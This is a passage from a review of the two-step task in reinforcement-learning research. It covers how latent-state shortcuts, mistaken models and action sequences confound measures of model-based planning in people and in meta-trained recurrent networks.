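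Fitting the latent-state model and the planner to the full sequence of choices can separate them. A regression weight averages over many trials, while a likelihood depends on how well a model predicts each choice. For example, suppose the latent-state agent puts the probability that b is richer at 0.10 and then wins in b. Its belief rises to about 0.32, but a is still more likely to be richer, so its probability of choosing A does not change. A planner that wins in b becomes at least slightly more likely to choose B. These differences largely disappear in an average, but over many trials they make one model's predictions measurably better.

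Akam and colleagues tested this with a model-recovery analysis. They simulated choices from five agents (two model-free learners, a planner, a reward-as-cue agent and a latent-state agent), then fitted all five models to each set of choices to check whether the choices were most probable under the model that had generated them. They were in every case, and all but one of the differences in fit were significant at p < 0.0001. All the models had the same number of free parameters on the reduced task, so none had an unfair advantage in flexibility.

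The exception was the comparison of the reward-as-cue and latent-state models on the reward-as-cue agent's choices (p = 0.027). This makes sense because the latent-state strategy can turn into the reward-as-cue strategy. If ω is at least 0.2 but below 0.5, a single contrary outcome always reverses the latent-state agent's belief. Apart from random errors, the agent's next choice then depends only on the last trial and follows the four-line rule.

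The recovery also worked on the original task, but the differences there were small. Real data are harder to classify because, as Akam and colleagues point out, experiments usually produce far fewer trials, no fitted model matches a subject's strategy exactly, and a subject may mix several strategies. The analysis can also choose only among the models the researcher includes. If those are a planner and model-free learners, without the latent-state model, a latent-state agent will be classified as a planner, because the planner's model fitted the latent-state agent's simulated choices better than either model-free model did.

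### What kind of model the latent-state agent has

The latent-state agent models how the task's hidden condition affects rewards in both states and how often that condition reverses, so a reward in b can lower the reward the agent expects in a. In this respect its model is richer than that of the standard planner, which treats the two states as unrelated. Akam and colleagues call this "a form of world model" and regard the distinction between model-based and model-free learning as a spectrum.

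But they define model-based reinforcement learning as using a model that predicts the next state from the chosen action, and the latent-state agent has no such model. Its fixed rule is to choose B when b is richer, but the rule doesn't include the fact that B usually leads to b. A planner makes the same choice by weighting each state's value by the probability of reaching it. Whoever or whatever set up the latent-state agent's rule has already made this calculation. If the common transitions reversed halfway through a session, the agent would keep choosing B when b was richer and would usually end up in a.

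Similarly, a commuter may have learned that one route is best at rush hour and another at other times. She then only has to work out whether it is rush hour, without thinking through the streets on either route. Akam and colleagues use this example to suggest that a latent-state strategy resembles a habit, except that an inferred condition triggers the response instead of a visible stimulus.

Akam and colleagues doubt that such strategies explain most of the model-based choices in human studies. People usually play only about 200 trials, and a player needs to see several reversals to discover that the location of a reward predicts the better option. Experimenters also usually explain the task's structure beforehand, which encourages planning. These reasons apply less to well-trained players. In one experiment they discuss, a demanding second task no longer disrupted people's apparently model-based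 choices after extensive training, possibly because people had switched from planning to a latent-state strategy. Animals often train for many sessions before an experimenter records from them, and artificial agents may play far more trials than any animal.

The version of the task also matters. In the original, a reward in a is only weak evidence that A is the better option, and the reward-as-cue agent showed a significant but weak signature. Researchers who widen the gap between good and bad options to make planning worthwhile also make the shortcut easier to learn.

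### Planners who look model-free

The usual measures can also make a planner look partly model-free. Hare and Feher da Silva rely mainly on this point to argue that many people plan with a mistaken model of the task. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes two simulated planners with different misconceptions about the task. Neither has a model-free component, but the regression and the hybrid model each classified both planners as mixtures of model-based and model-free control.

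One of these planners learns more from common transitions than from rare ones, with learning rates of 0.8 and 0.2. A person might do this if she thought rare transitions were glitches that revealed little about the state she landed in. Suppose she values states a and b at 0.5 each, and choosing A leads to state a 70% of the time, while choosing B leads to state b 70% of the time. If she chooses A and is rewarded in state a, her value for that state rises to 0.9, which puts A ahead of B by 0.16. If she chooses A but is rewarded in state b, her value for that state rises to 0.6, which puts B ahead by 0.04. Averaged over the two transitions, a reward makes her more likely to repeat her choice, which shows up in the regression as model-free learning.

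The other planner treats one first-stage symbol as unlucky and halves the value of whatever follows it. If A is the unlucky symbol, the planner mostly chooses B. When its value for state b rises by 0.10, B gains 0.07 and A gains 0.015, so B's advantage clearly grows. When its value for state a rises by 0.10, A gains 0.035 and B gains 0.03, so B's advantage barely shrinks. A reward after B's common transition therefore makes the planner more likely to repeat B, while a reward after B's rare transition makes it barely more likely to switch, so here too reward appears to strengthen the choice that preceded it.

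To reduce such misconceptions, the researchers presented the task as a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. Forty-five people played one of two versions, one about magic carpets and the other about spaceships. The transition and reward probabilities were the same as in the original 2011 study. The median mixing weight was 0.76 in the magic-carpet version and 0.79 in the spaceship version, compared with 0.39 in the original study and 0.27 among the 206 people who played the original task for Kool and colleagues. The interaction of reward and transition was 5.9 times as large in both new versions as in the data from Kool and colleagues.

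The comparison is between separate studies, so differences between the participants may explain some of the gap. Detailed stories don't always eliminate the effect of reward. People given the magic-carpet instructions have also shown mixed behaviour, even after researchers excluded players who misunderstood the task.

The spaceship version tested more directly where the remaining effect of reward came from. Its first-stage screen could show different stimuli with the same meaning. A simple model-free learner attaches a reward to the stimulus it chose, so the reward should have less influence when the next trial shows a different stimulus. Instead, the effect of reward was similar across stimuli with the same meaning. This is hard to reconcile with simple model-free learning and suggests that players were reasoning about what the stimuli meant, perhaps with a wrong model.

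### Playing without instructions

If instructions matter this much, testing people without them should show what they can learn from experience alone. Castro-Rodrigues and Akam (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, gave participants a task with almost no instructions. Participants saw four circles and chose between the upper and lower ones with the arrow keys. The left or right circle then lit up, and pressing its key sometimes produced a coin. Common transitions occurred 80% of the time, and the reward probabilities changed in blocks. Participants played four sessions of 300 trials in one day.

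In the first session, the choices of 67 healthy volunteers looked model-free. Reward strongly affected whether they repeated a choice (coefficient 1.17), while its interaction with the transition was small and not significant (0.10). The interaction had grown by the third session, but a model with a planning component fitted significantly better than a purely model-free one for only 10 of the 67. Slowing the game down with enforced pauses made little difference, as 3 of 20 volunteers in that version met the same criterion in the third session.

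The experimenters then explained the task to some of the volunteers. Among those who had not met the criterion for planning, 21 of the 41 who received the explanation met it in the fourth session, compared with 1 of the 16 who received no explanation. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefited about as much from the explanation as healthy volunteers, although their interaction had not grown significantly during the uninstructed sessions. A low planning score in this group may therefore partly reflect difficulty discovering the task's structure rather than an inability to use it.

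Castro-Rodrigues and Akam also checked whether mistaken planning could explain the uninstructed choices. They tested three model-based agents with incorrect beliefs about the task, and all three fitted the choices worse than the standard models did in both the first and the third session. This is evidence against the idea that apparently model-free behaviour is always confused planning, but it doesn't rule it out, because people can misunderstand a task in many other ways.

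The criterion for planning also doesn't show that the players who met it were looking ahead. It compares a mixed model with a model-free one, and a latent-state player would probably meet it too. The players had 900 trials with fixed transitions to discover a shortcut. The explanation doesn't settle whether they were looking ahead, since a player who learns that the upper circle usually leads to the left can work out a rule once (press up whenever the left side is giving rewards) and follow it from then on.

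Players can also know the transitions without using them to choose. In the first session, volunteers took an average of 399 milliseconds to press the second key after a common transition and 514 milliseconds after a rare one. They had learned which circle to expect, but their choices showed no sign of this. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* also reports that, in the classic task with random transitions, participants' mouse movements showed they often knew which second-stage state was coming, yet they did not use this knowledge in their first-stage choices. One explanation is that using it would not have earned them more. The model-based signature is therefore a poor test of whether a player has a model of the task, because it appears only if the player also uses that model to assign credit for rewards.

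### Planning whole sequences

A player who plans correctly can still look model-free if she plans in larger units. Morris and Cushman examine a proposal by Dezfouli and Balleine that people combine frequently paired actions into a sequence, as they do when tying their shoes. Under this proposal, a player with first-stage options L1 and R1 and second-stage options L2 and R2 chooses among six plans: L1 alone, R1 alone, and the sequences L1–L2, L1–R2, R1–L2 and R1–R2. Once she starts L1–L2, she takes L2 at the second stage whichever state appears.

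In the original task, every win ends with the same picture of money. Suppose a player carries out L1–L2, passes through the rare state, and wins. If she ignores the state in between, she learns only that L1–L2 led to money. When she plans her next trial, she rates that sequence more highly and repeats L1. She is planning with a model of what her sequences lead to, but her choices show the effect of reward that researchers attribute to model-free learning.

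Morris and Cushman realised that this imitation depends on having only two possible outcomes, so they replaced the win or zero with a payoff between −5 and +5 points. A player who still grouped endings by their payoff would have to track 11 endings and 44 probabilities. Treating each combination of a second-stage state and an action as a separate ending whose value drifts is much simpler.

In that case, a planner who uses action sequences responds differently to a rare transition. Say L1 leads to a green state and R1 to a yellow one, each 80% of the time. The planner carries out L1–L2, lands in yellow, and gets a high payoff, which raises her value for taking L2 in yellow by one point. L1–L2 reaches yellow only 20% of the time, so its value rises by 0.2 points, while R1–L2 reaches yellow 80% of the time, so its value rises by 0.8. She should therefore switch to R1. In simulations, a planner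 with action sequences showed an overall effect of reward in the original task but not in the version with graded payoffs.

In two experiments with modified tasks, Morris and Cushman found that people still showed the model-free effect of reward but also gave clear evidence of planning with action sequences. They conclude that both mechanisms contribute to behaviour that looks habitual. The experiments show that action sequences alone can't explain the reward effect, but they don't rule out that people plan with some kinds of mistaken model. For example, a planner who learns less from rare transitions than from common ones would show an overall effect of reward even with graded payoffs.

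## Meta-trained recurrent agents on the task

Neural networks can learn the two-step task from reward alone, and their choices then show the model-based signature. Most of the experiments come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and used recurrent networks, in which activity from one step feeds into the next and serves as short-term memory. The training algorithm was model-free, and the researchers didn't give the networks the transition probabilities or a planning procedure. The networks learned whatever produces the signature through practice, but long practice with unchanging transitions also makes it easy to learn a shortcut instead of planning.

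### How meta-reinforcement learning works

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, combined a recurrent network, a series of related tasks, and inputs that tell the network what it last did and what reward followed. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The computer draws a task at random from a family of tasks. In one draw, state a might be the richer state, and in the next it might be b.
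2. It resets the network's activity, which erases the short-term memory of the previous task.
3. The network plays the task for a fixed number of trials, called an episode. At each step it receives the current state, its last action and the last reward, and it chooses an action.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the network's connection weights slightly.
5. After many episodes, the researchers freeze the weights and test the network on newly drawn tasks.

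After training, the network's weights are fixed, but it still gets better at each new task during an episode. This improvement must come from the network's activity, which carries information about earlier actions and rewards. The weights determine how that history affects the next choice, and in this sense they contain a learning algorithm. Meta-RL therefore involves a slow algorithm that adjusts the weights and a fast one that runs in the network's activity.

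The slow algorithm in these experiments is called advantage actor-critic. The network has two outputs, a probability for each action and a value V, which is its estimate of the reward to come. The algorithm compares V with R, the reward that actually followed (later rewards count for less), and changes the weights in proportion to

δ·∇log π(a) + β_v·δ·∇V + β_e·∇H, where δ = R − V

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. If an action turned out better than expected, δ is positive, and the first term makes that action more likely in similar circumstances. The second term moves the value estimate towards R. The third keeps the choices somewhat random (H measures their randomness), so that the network doesn't settle on one action too early. The constants β_v and β_e scale the last two terms. None of the terms compares a predicted next state with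 the actual one, so the network isn't directly trained to learn the transitions and learns about them only if that brings more reward.

The fast algorithm can differ greatly from the slow one. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained networks on a game with two options whose chances of reward were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. The slow algorithm had a learning rate of 0.00005. The learning rate that best described the trained networks' choices was orders of magnitude higher, and it rose further when the chances were volatile.

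The fast algorithm also depends on what the training tasks have in common. In another two-option game, Wang and colleagues trained some networks on options with unrelated chances of reward and others on linked options, whose chances always added up to one, so that a loss on one option was evidence for the other. The networks trained on linked options did better than the others when tested on linked options and worse when tested on unrelated ones. The two second-stage states in their version of the two-step task are linked in the same way, so a network can use rewards in one state to infer the value of the other.

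### The first two-step network

The 2016 network was small, with 48 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which use learned gates to control what they store, forget and pass on. Each episode lasted ten trials. Each first-stage action led to its common second-stage state 75% of the time and to the other state 25% of the time, and these probabilities were the same in every episode. In each episode, one second-stage state, chosen at random, gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time.

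If a is the richer state, the two first-stage actions are worth

A: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

B: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

Wang and colleagues give 0.9 and 0.1 as the expected values of the two actions, but those are the values of the states. The actions' expected values differ by 0.40, still far more than in the task Daw and colleagues gave to people, so this network could earn substantially more reward by learning which action leads where.

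The network has to remember the second-stage state for at least one step, because it receives the reward as an input on the next step, when the first-stage state is shown again. For example, if it wins in b, its next input contains the first-stage state and the win, and only the network's own activity can record that the win came from b.

With its weights frozen, the network showed the model-based signature in its stay probabilities, a result Wang and colleagues describe as a "perfectly model-based profile". A simple model-free learner can also show an interaction between reward and transition, but unlike an agent with a perfectly model-based profile, it would still repeat its choices more often after a reward than after none, whatever the transition.

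When the researchers withheld the reward input, performance fell to chance. The correct answer changes at random from episode to episode, so the frozen weights can't contain it and the network has to work it out from the rewards it receives. Every strategy needs those rewards, so this control doesn't show how the network uses them.

Wang and colleagues do not claim that the network plans. They cite Akam and colleagues' argument that a model-free system with a suitable state representation can produce the same pattern, and write that "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates". They also mention earlier recurrent networks that learned to approximate dynamic programming, a planning method, when trained on random mazes. More varied training might therefore lead to more explicit planning. For structured families of tasks, they expect meta-RL to produce algorithms in a grey area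 between model-free and model-based.

The task's design supports their suspicion. The reward-as-cue strategy, which chooses A after a win in a or a zero in b and chooses B otherwise, picks the better action on 90% of trials after the first, so it wins 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 66% of those trials. A player who knew the richer state from the start would win 70%. A network could therefore get most of the available reward with a rule that stay probabilities cannot distinguish from planning.

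### Networks compared with rats

The 2018 experiment used longer episodes and a finer analysis. Wang and Kurth-Nelson followed the version of the task that Miller and colleagues had given to rats, with common transitions on 80% of trials. One second-stage state again gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the two probabilities now had a 2.5% chance of swapping before each trial. The network had the same number of LSTM units as before. It trained for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, and the researchers then tested it with frozen weights on 300 more episodes. They repeated the training eight times from different random starting points.

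The networks' stay probabilities showed the model-based signature, as the rats' had. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also ran a lagged regression on the networks' choices, compared the result with the average weights of 21 rats, and described both as model-based. They were looking for robust qualitative patterns and did not tune the networks to match the rats.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson say that the rats' regression pattern rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism, and they present the networks' regression as the counterpart of the rats'. But a lagged regression can exclude only the reward-as-cue strategy, because the latent-state strategy produces the same kind of pattern as planning.

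The networks had ideal conditions for learning the latent-state strategy. The transition probabilities were the same in every training and test episode, so the rule "choose B when b is richer" was always correct. Training covered a million trials, during which the richer state swapped about 25,000 times. This was far more swaps than human players experienced, and Akam and colleagues thought those players were unlikely to discover the strategy.

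Looking ahead could not have brought the networks more reward either. In both states, one of the two possible outcomes is nine times as likely if a is richer, and the other is nine times as likely if b is richer, so the player learns equally much in either state and never has to visit one just to gather information. The best player infers which state is richer and takes the action that usually leads there. With fixed transitions, it earns the same reward whether it works out that action on every trial or has learned it once.

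The rewards in this version also explain why model-free training leads away from model-free choices:

| First-stage strategy | Trials won |
|---|---|
| Choose at random | 50% |
| Repeat after a win, switch after a zero | 61% |
| Reward-as-cue strategy | 68% |
| Always know the richer state | 74% |

The second and third strategies use equally little information. One combines the outcome with the last action, and the other with the last state. The state is more informative because the outcome depends on it directly, and on the action only through the transition. An algorithm that strengthens whatever brings reward will therefore favour choices that depend on the state, which produce the model-based signature.

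### Prediction errors

Wang and Kurth-Nelson also examined the networks' prediction errors. They proposed that the brain works like a meta-RL system, in which prediction errors carried by dopamine slowly train the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then does the fast learning. If so, dopamine should reflect what the prefrontal cortex has inferred about the task, since the prefrontal cortex supplies the reward prediction. This could explain why Daw and colleagues found model-based prediction errors in the human ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine.

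To test this in a network, the researchers ran two reference learners on the same trials. The model-free learner, SARSA(0), keeps a separate value for each action in each state and updates it only after taking that action. The model-based learner was given the transition probabilities and tracked the probability that state a was the richer one.

The two reference learners differ in whether the outcome in one state changes their value for the other. Suppose the model-based learner assigns equal probability to both conditions and then receives no reward in a. Its expected reward in b rises from 0.50 to about 0.80, because a zero in a suggests that b is more likely to be rewarded. SARSA(0)'s value for b stays the same. If the next visit to b yields no reward, the negative prediction error is therefore much larger for the model-based learner than for SARSA(0).

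The model-based learner's prediction errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors (r² = 0.89). The model-based and model-free learners often agree, so the researchers removed from the model-free errors everything that the model-based errors could account for. The remainder was almost unrelated to the network's errors (r² = 5.8 × 10⁻⁷). The analysis covered 30 episodes played by one of the eight networks, but Wang and Kurth-Nelson report that other runs generally gave very similar results.

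These figures are good evidence that the network infers the hidden condition. They are much weaker evidence of planning, because the model-based reference makes the same inference as a latent-state agent. If this reference is 80% confident that a is richer, it expects a reward with probability 0.74 in a and 0.26 in b, and it values A at 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.64. A network could arrive at 0.64 without calculating this sum, because training moves its value estimate towards the rewards that follow, and choosing A at that level of confidence wins 64% of the time. Any network that infers the condition well and predicts its own rewards accurately will have similar prediction errors, however it chooses its actions.

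Another simulation by Wang and Kurth-Nelson shows that such errors can arise when there is nothing to plan. They trained a network on a task from monkey research in which a target appears on the left or the right and the player has to respond to it. Only one of the two targets brings a reward, and sometimes they swap. After the reward for one target changed, the network's prediction error for the other target changed too, as dopamine responses had in the monkeys. The player doesn't choose which target appears, so the effect comes only from inferring which target is currently rewarded.

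Unlike Daw and colleagues' human participants, the two-step network showed no sign of a model-free component in its choices or its prediction errors. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory makes predictions that animal experiments could test. For instance, disrupting brief dopamine signals during initial training should hinder the development of model-based control, and damaging the prefrontal cortex should remove the model-based part of the dopamine signal.

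### Remembering a particular trial

A standard meta-RL network loses its short-term memory at the end of every episode, and even within an episode it has no way to look up one particular trial. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, added a long-term memory that stores copies of the LSTM's internal state, each with a cue such as a string of binary digits. When a similar cue appears later, the agent retrieves the stored state and adds it to the current one:

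c_t = i·c_in + f·c_(t−1) + r·c_ep

The new internal state c_t combines new input (c_in), the previous internal state (c_(t−1)) and the retrieved one (c_ep). The network learns when to open the gates i, f and r, which take values between 0 and 1 and control how much of each gets through.

In *Episodic Control as Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested this agent on a two-step task. Common transitions occurred 90% of the time in every episode. The reward probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, with a 10% chance of swapping before each trial. The first 50 trials of an episode were ordinary. On each of the last 50, the agent saw a cue from an earlier trial before its first choice. If it then reached the same second-stage state as on that earlier trial, it received the same reward as before; otherwise, the usual probabilities applied.

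Suppose the cue comes from a trial on which the agent chose A, reached b through a rare transition and won. Returning to b now guarantees a win. If the other state gives a win half the time on average, choosing B wins with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and repeating A wins with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Ritter and colleagues fitted a choice model with four components, which differ in the trial they draw on and in what they do with it:

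| | Incremental (recent trials) | Episodic (the cued trial) |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Repeat a choice that won | Repeat the cued trial's choice if it won |
| Model-based | Head for a state that gave a reward | Head for the cued trial's state if it gave a reward |

Each component gives a difference in value between the two first-stage actions. The model multiplies each difference by a fitted weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability of choosing one of the actions. Ritter and colleagues fitted the model separately to cued and uncued trials, using 500 test episodes with the agent's weights frozen.

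On uncued trials, both incremental components contributed to the agent's choices. On cued trials, the episodic model-based component also contributed, and the incremental model-based component contributed less. The episodic model-free component contributed nothing. Vikbladh, Shohamy and Daw had found the same pattern in people who played a similar task. The agent also won more often on cued trials than an otherwise identical agent without the long-term memory.

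The influence of recent trials on cued trials is a little odd because it could not have helped. A remembered win or zero is certain to repeat, while the other state pays out with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The best choice is therefore to return to a remembered win and avoid a remembered zero, whatever has happened since. Ritter and colleagues interpret the influence as a partial attempt to continue the strategy from the uncued trials.

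The task makes it especially hard to tell planning from a shortcut. The reward probabilities swap so often that a player can never be more than 90% confident about which state is richer on the coming trial. Those are odds of at most nine to one, and a contrary outcome is nine times as likely if the other state is richer, so a single contrary outcome is always enough to change the player's mind. The best strategy on uncued trials is therefore the reward-as-cue rule itself, which wins about 70% of the time.

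The same rule could account for the episodic model-based choices. The retrieved memory contains the state the agent reached and the reward it received. If the network treats this memory like the trial that has just ended, a remembered win in b leads it to choose B without using the transition probabilities. None of the four components represents such a rule, so the fit would attribute these choices to model-based control whether the network used the rule or the transition probabilities. The experiment does show that a network can learn to apply one strategy to both recent events and a single recalled event, and that the model-free training algorithm is enough to teach it this.

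### Two policies in one agent

These networks give little idea of why people's choices appear to mix model-based and model-free control. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, trained an agent in which both patterns can develop side by side. It consists of two recurrent networks with the same inputs. One produces the control policy, which determines what the agent does, and the other produces a simpler default policy. (A policy is a mapping from situations to action probabilities.) Training maximises

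expected reward − λ·[L(default) + L(control | default)]

The first L measures the complexity of the default policy. The researchers keep it low by adding noise to the default network's activity in a way that penalises the network for storing information in its weights. The second L measures how far the control policy departs from the default. The constant λ sets how much these two terms matter compared with reward. The agent does best if the default policy captures common behaviour with little complexity and the control policy overrides it only when that brings enough extra reward.

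Moskovitz and colleagues changed the two-step task so that the transition probabilities sometimes reversed, with A then leading mostly to b, and a cue told the agent when this had happened. They explain that the change widens the difference in complexity between the model-based and model-free patterns. With fixed transitions, the two may differ little in complexity, because repeating a rewarded action requires the last action and outcome, while following the reward-as-cue rule requires the last state and outcome. When transitions can reverse, the reward-as-cue rule also requires the cue.

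With carefully chosen settings, the control policy showed the model-based pattern and the default policy showed the model-free one. The control policy makes the agent's choices, so they looked model-based. When the researchers removed the control network and let the default policy act, the choices shifted away from the model-based pattern. Moskovitz and colleagues compare this shift to findings from human studies in which disrupting the prefrontal cortex reduced model-based control in the two-step task.

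The neat division between the two policies depended on the settings. Across much of the range tested, the policies showed mixed patterns, and either one could be mainly model-based, mainly model-free or mainly perseverative. Moskovitz and colleagues see this as an advantage, since people and animals also show a variety of mixed patterns. But a framework that can produce every combination gains little support from producing the one researchers expected. The result is better evidence that a mixture can arise from a trade-off between reward and simplicity, without a designer assigning one kind of learning to each network.

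The reversals are also a more demanding test than the fixed transitions in the DeepMind experiments of 2016 and 2018, because a latent-state agent with a single fixed rule would fail. Success still doesn't require planning, since the cue announces each reversal and a network with enough training can learn one rule for each arrangement and use the cue to select between them. A stricter test would use transition probabilities that did not appear in training and that the network had to learn from experience.

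The same agent also reproduced a result from research on habits. In contingency degradation, an animal first earns a reward by pressing a lever, and the experimenter then delivers rewards whether or not it presses. Animals trained for longer are slower to stop pressing. Moskovitz and colleagues found the same in their agent, because a long period of rewarded pressing gradually makes pressing part of the default policy, and the control policy is then penalized for departing from it. Removing the default policy weakened the effect. The agent's behaviour thus became less flexible with practice, as a habit does, but the experiment changed only whether the agent had to press to get the reward and kept the reward's value the same.

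## What the trained recurrent networks compute

A network that shows the model-based signature may be looking ahead through the transitions, or it may be inferring which second-stage state is richer and then following a fixed rule. The theory of meta-learning predicts what such a network has to keep in memory, and researchers have compared trained networks with models of both strategies. There is good evidence that the networks infer the richer state. It is much harder to establish whether they also look ahead, because both strategies lead to the same choices when the transitions are fixed.

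### Why training favours Bayesian inference

During meta-training, the network receives only the states it reaches and the rewards it earns, with no signal indicating which state is richer. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this pushes a network towards Bayesian inference without being programmed to apply Bayes' rule.

The network learns how to respond to each history from the statistics of its training data. Suppose common transitions occur 80% of the time, the two states give rewards with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and these probabilities swap before 2.5% of trials. Among training episodes that begin with a reward in b, b is the richer state on the second trial 78.5% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, but the network doesn't have to calculate it. After this beginning, choosing B on the second trial earns a reward about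 60% of the time and choosing A about 40%, so training on reward makes the network more likely to choose B. It learns responses to other histories in the same way. Ortega and colleagues call this amortized inference, because the network learns the statistics slowly during training and can then go directly from a history to a response.

Because a network can't store a separate response for every possible history, it needs a summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting the future. Statisticians call this a sufficient statistic. Ortega and colleagues illustrate it with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, then after n tosses with h heads, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so a predictor needs only these two counts. When they trained a network of 20 LSTM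 units to predict such tosses and plotted its memory in two dimensions, the points formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts.

In the two-step task, a single number, the current belief about which state is richer, can summarize everything from past trials that the network can use. A trial can go eight ways (two first-stage choices, two states and two outcomes), so three trials can go 512 ways. But each trial is evidence either that state a is richer (a reward in a or a zero in b) or that state b is, and always with the same strength. Three trials from the same starting point therefore lead to at most eight different beliefs.

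A player needs only one belief, about which state is currently more likely to give a reward, because nothing else in the task changes. If the transitions also reversed without warning, the player would need a second belief, about which action usually leads to which state. The original human task requires a player to track more because its four reward probabilities drift independently.

The theory describes a network that has found the best solution to its training problem. A real network may be too small to implement that solution, or its training may get stuck before reaching it. The theory also doesn't specify how the network gets from its belief to its choice, so a network that looks ahead and one that follows a fixed rule can both be optimal.

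### How closely trained networks follow the theory

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution, the one that does best on average across the family of tasks. An LSTM network predicted the next item in a random series in ten of the tasks and chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs in the other four. None of the tasks had a first choice that led to a second state, so the results concern inference and not planning.

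The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal solution. Networks trained from different random starting points differed at first but converged on that solution.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the memory states of the two kinds of agent. They gave a network and the optimal agent the same history, reduced the network's activity to its few main dimensions, and trained another network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's. If the translated states still produce the right outputs, one agent can substitute for the other.

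Mapping the network's states to the optimal agent's worked well, but the reverse mapping did not always preserve the outputs. The researchers suspect that the networks retain distinctions that are irrelevant to the task. Training does not reward the networks for discarding them. For example, the optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may be in a different state after each. The reverse mapping cannot recover both network states because it assigns only one to each state of the optimal predictor.

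In the tasks with two options, the researchers could map even untrained networks' states onto the optimal agent's quite closely. They suggest that a large random network's activity retains its whole input history, so a flexible mapping can recover the optimal agent's belief from that activity. But an untrained network has not learned to act on that belief. Recovering a belief from a network's activity is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

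The items and payoffs in these 14 tasks followed fixed probabilities within each episode, whereas in the two-step task, which state is richer can change at any time. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) raises the question of whether networks trained in changing conditions approach the Bayesian solution or settle on a solution that Bayesian theory describes poorly. Answering this question for the two-step task requires studying networks trained on it.

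### Looking inside two-step networks

Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the task and treated each trial's activity as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The points were grouped by second-stage state and reward. Within each group, they formed a curve, and a point's position along the curve roughly matched the network's probability of choosing each action.

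This arrangement holds more information than the latent-state strategy needs. The group indicates how the last trial ended, and the position along the curve seems to reflect the network's belief based on the whole history. An agent that tracked only its belief would not need to distinguish a reward in b from a zero in a, since both are equally good evidence for b. Ji-An and Mattar therefore describe the networks as having learned an "augmented" latent-state representation, which resembles the extra distinctions that Mikulik and colleagues inferred in their networks.

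To find out what the curves represented, researchers fitted four families of models to the networks' action probabilities: model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best, but only the latent-state model's choice probabilities matched the networks' from trial to trial. With more training, a network's activity came closer to the latent-state pattern.

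These findings come from a conference abstract that reports neither fit scores nor the number of networks trained, but they agree with a later, fuller analysis from the same group.

### Reading a network's strategy from its changes of preference

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) mainly studied animals and people. They fitted networks of a few units to each subject's choices and then worked out how the networks operated. They also analysed artificial agents trained by meta-RL, but for the agents they fitted standard models to the choices and compared the models with the agents directly.

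The agents closely resembled Wang and Kurth-Nelson's, with 48 LSTM units and the same training algorithm. The task had the same transition and swap probabilities (80% common transitions and a 2.5% chance of a swap on each trial), but the second-stage states gave rewards with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Each trial had three time steps, so that the choice, the second-stage state and the reward reached the network at different times. An agent lost 0.1 points for failing to choose when it should have or for acting when it should have waited. The researchers trained five agents from different random starting points.

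The agents averaged 0.64 rewards per trial, compared with 0.5 for random choice and 0.68 for a player who always knows the correct action. The reward-as-cue strategy, which uses only the last trial, would earn about 0.60 on this version, so the agents must also have used older trials.

Ji-An and colleagues measured an agent's preference as a logit, the logarithm of the odds of choosing action A over action B. The logit is zero when the agent is indifferent, positive when it favours A and negative when it favours B. A phase portrait plots one point per trial, with the agent's preference before the outcome on the horizontal axis and the change in preference after it on the vertical axis. Trials with the same choice, state and outcome get the same colour. Where the points of one colour cross zero on the vertical axis, that kind of trial does not change the preference.

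Different strategies produce different portraits. The table compares an agent that infers which state is richer with a model-based learner that has a learning rate of 0.5. The learner stores one number for both states, so a's value is always the negative of b's. Each agent's preference ranges from −1 (entirely for B) to +1 (entirely for A), and its logit is a fixed multiple of that preference.

| Preference before the trial | Inference, reward in a | Inference, no reward in a | Value learning, reward in a | Value learning, no reward in a |
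|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (strongly for B) | +0.43 | −0.10 | +0.90 | +0.40 |
| 0 (indifferent) | +0.57 | −0.57 | +0.50 | 0 |
| +0.8 (strongly for A) | +0.10 | −0.43 | +0.10 | −0.40 |

The value learner moves its preference halfway to a target on every trial, so its points lie on straight lines and the most surprising rewards change its preference most. The inferring agent's points lie on curves. If it is already confident that b is richer, one reward in a shifts its preference less than if it were undecided. A reward of zero in a shifts the inferring agent's preference towards b, but pulls the value learner's back towards indifference, even if that means favouring A more than before.

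The standard planner keeps separate values for a and b, so its points don't fall on single lines. Suppose a's value is 0.2 higher than b's, at 0.9 and 0.7 in one case and 0.3 and 0.1 in another. The planner's preference is the same in both cases, but with a learning rate of 0.5, a reward in a increases the difference by 0.05 in the first case and by 0.35 in the second.

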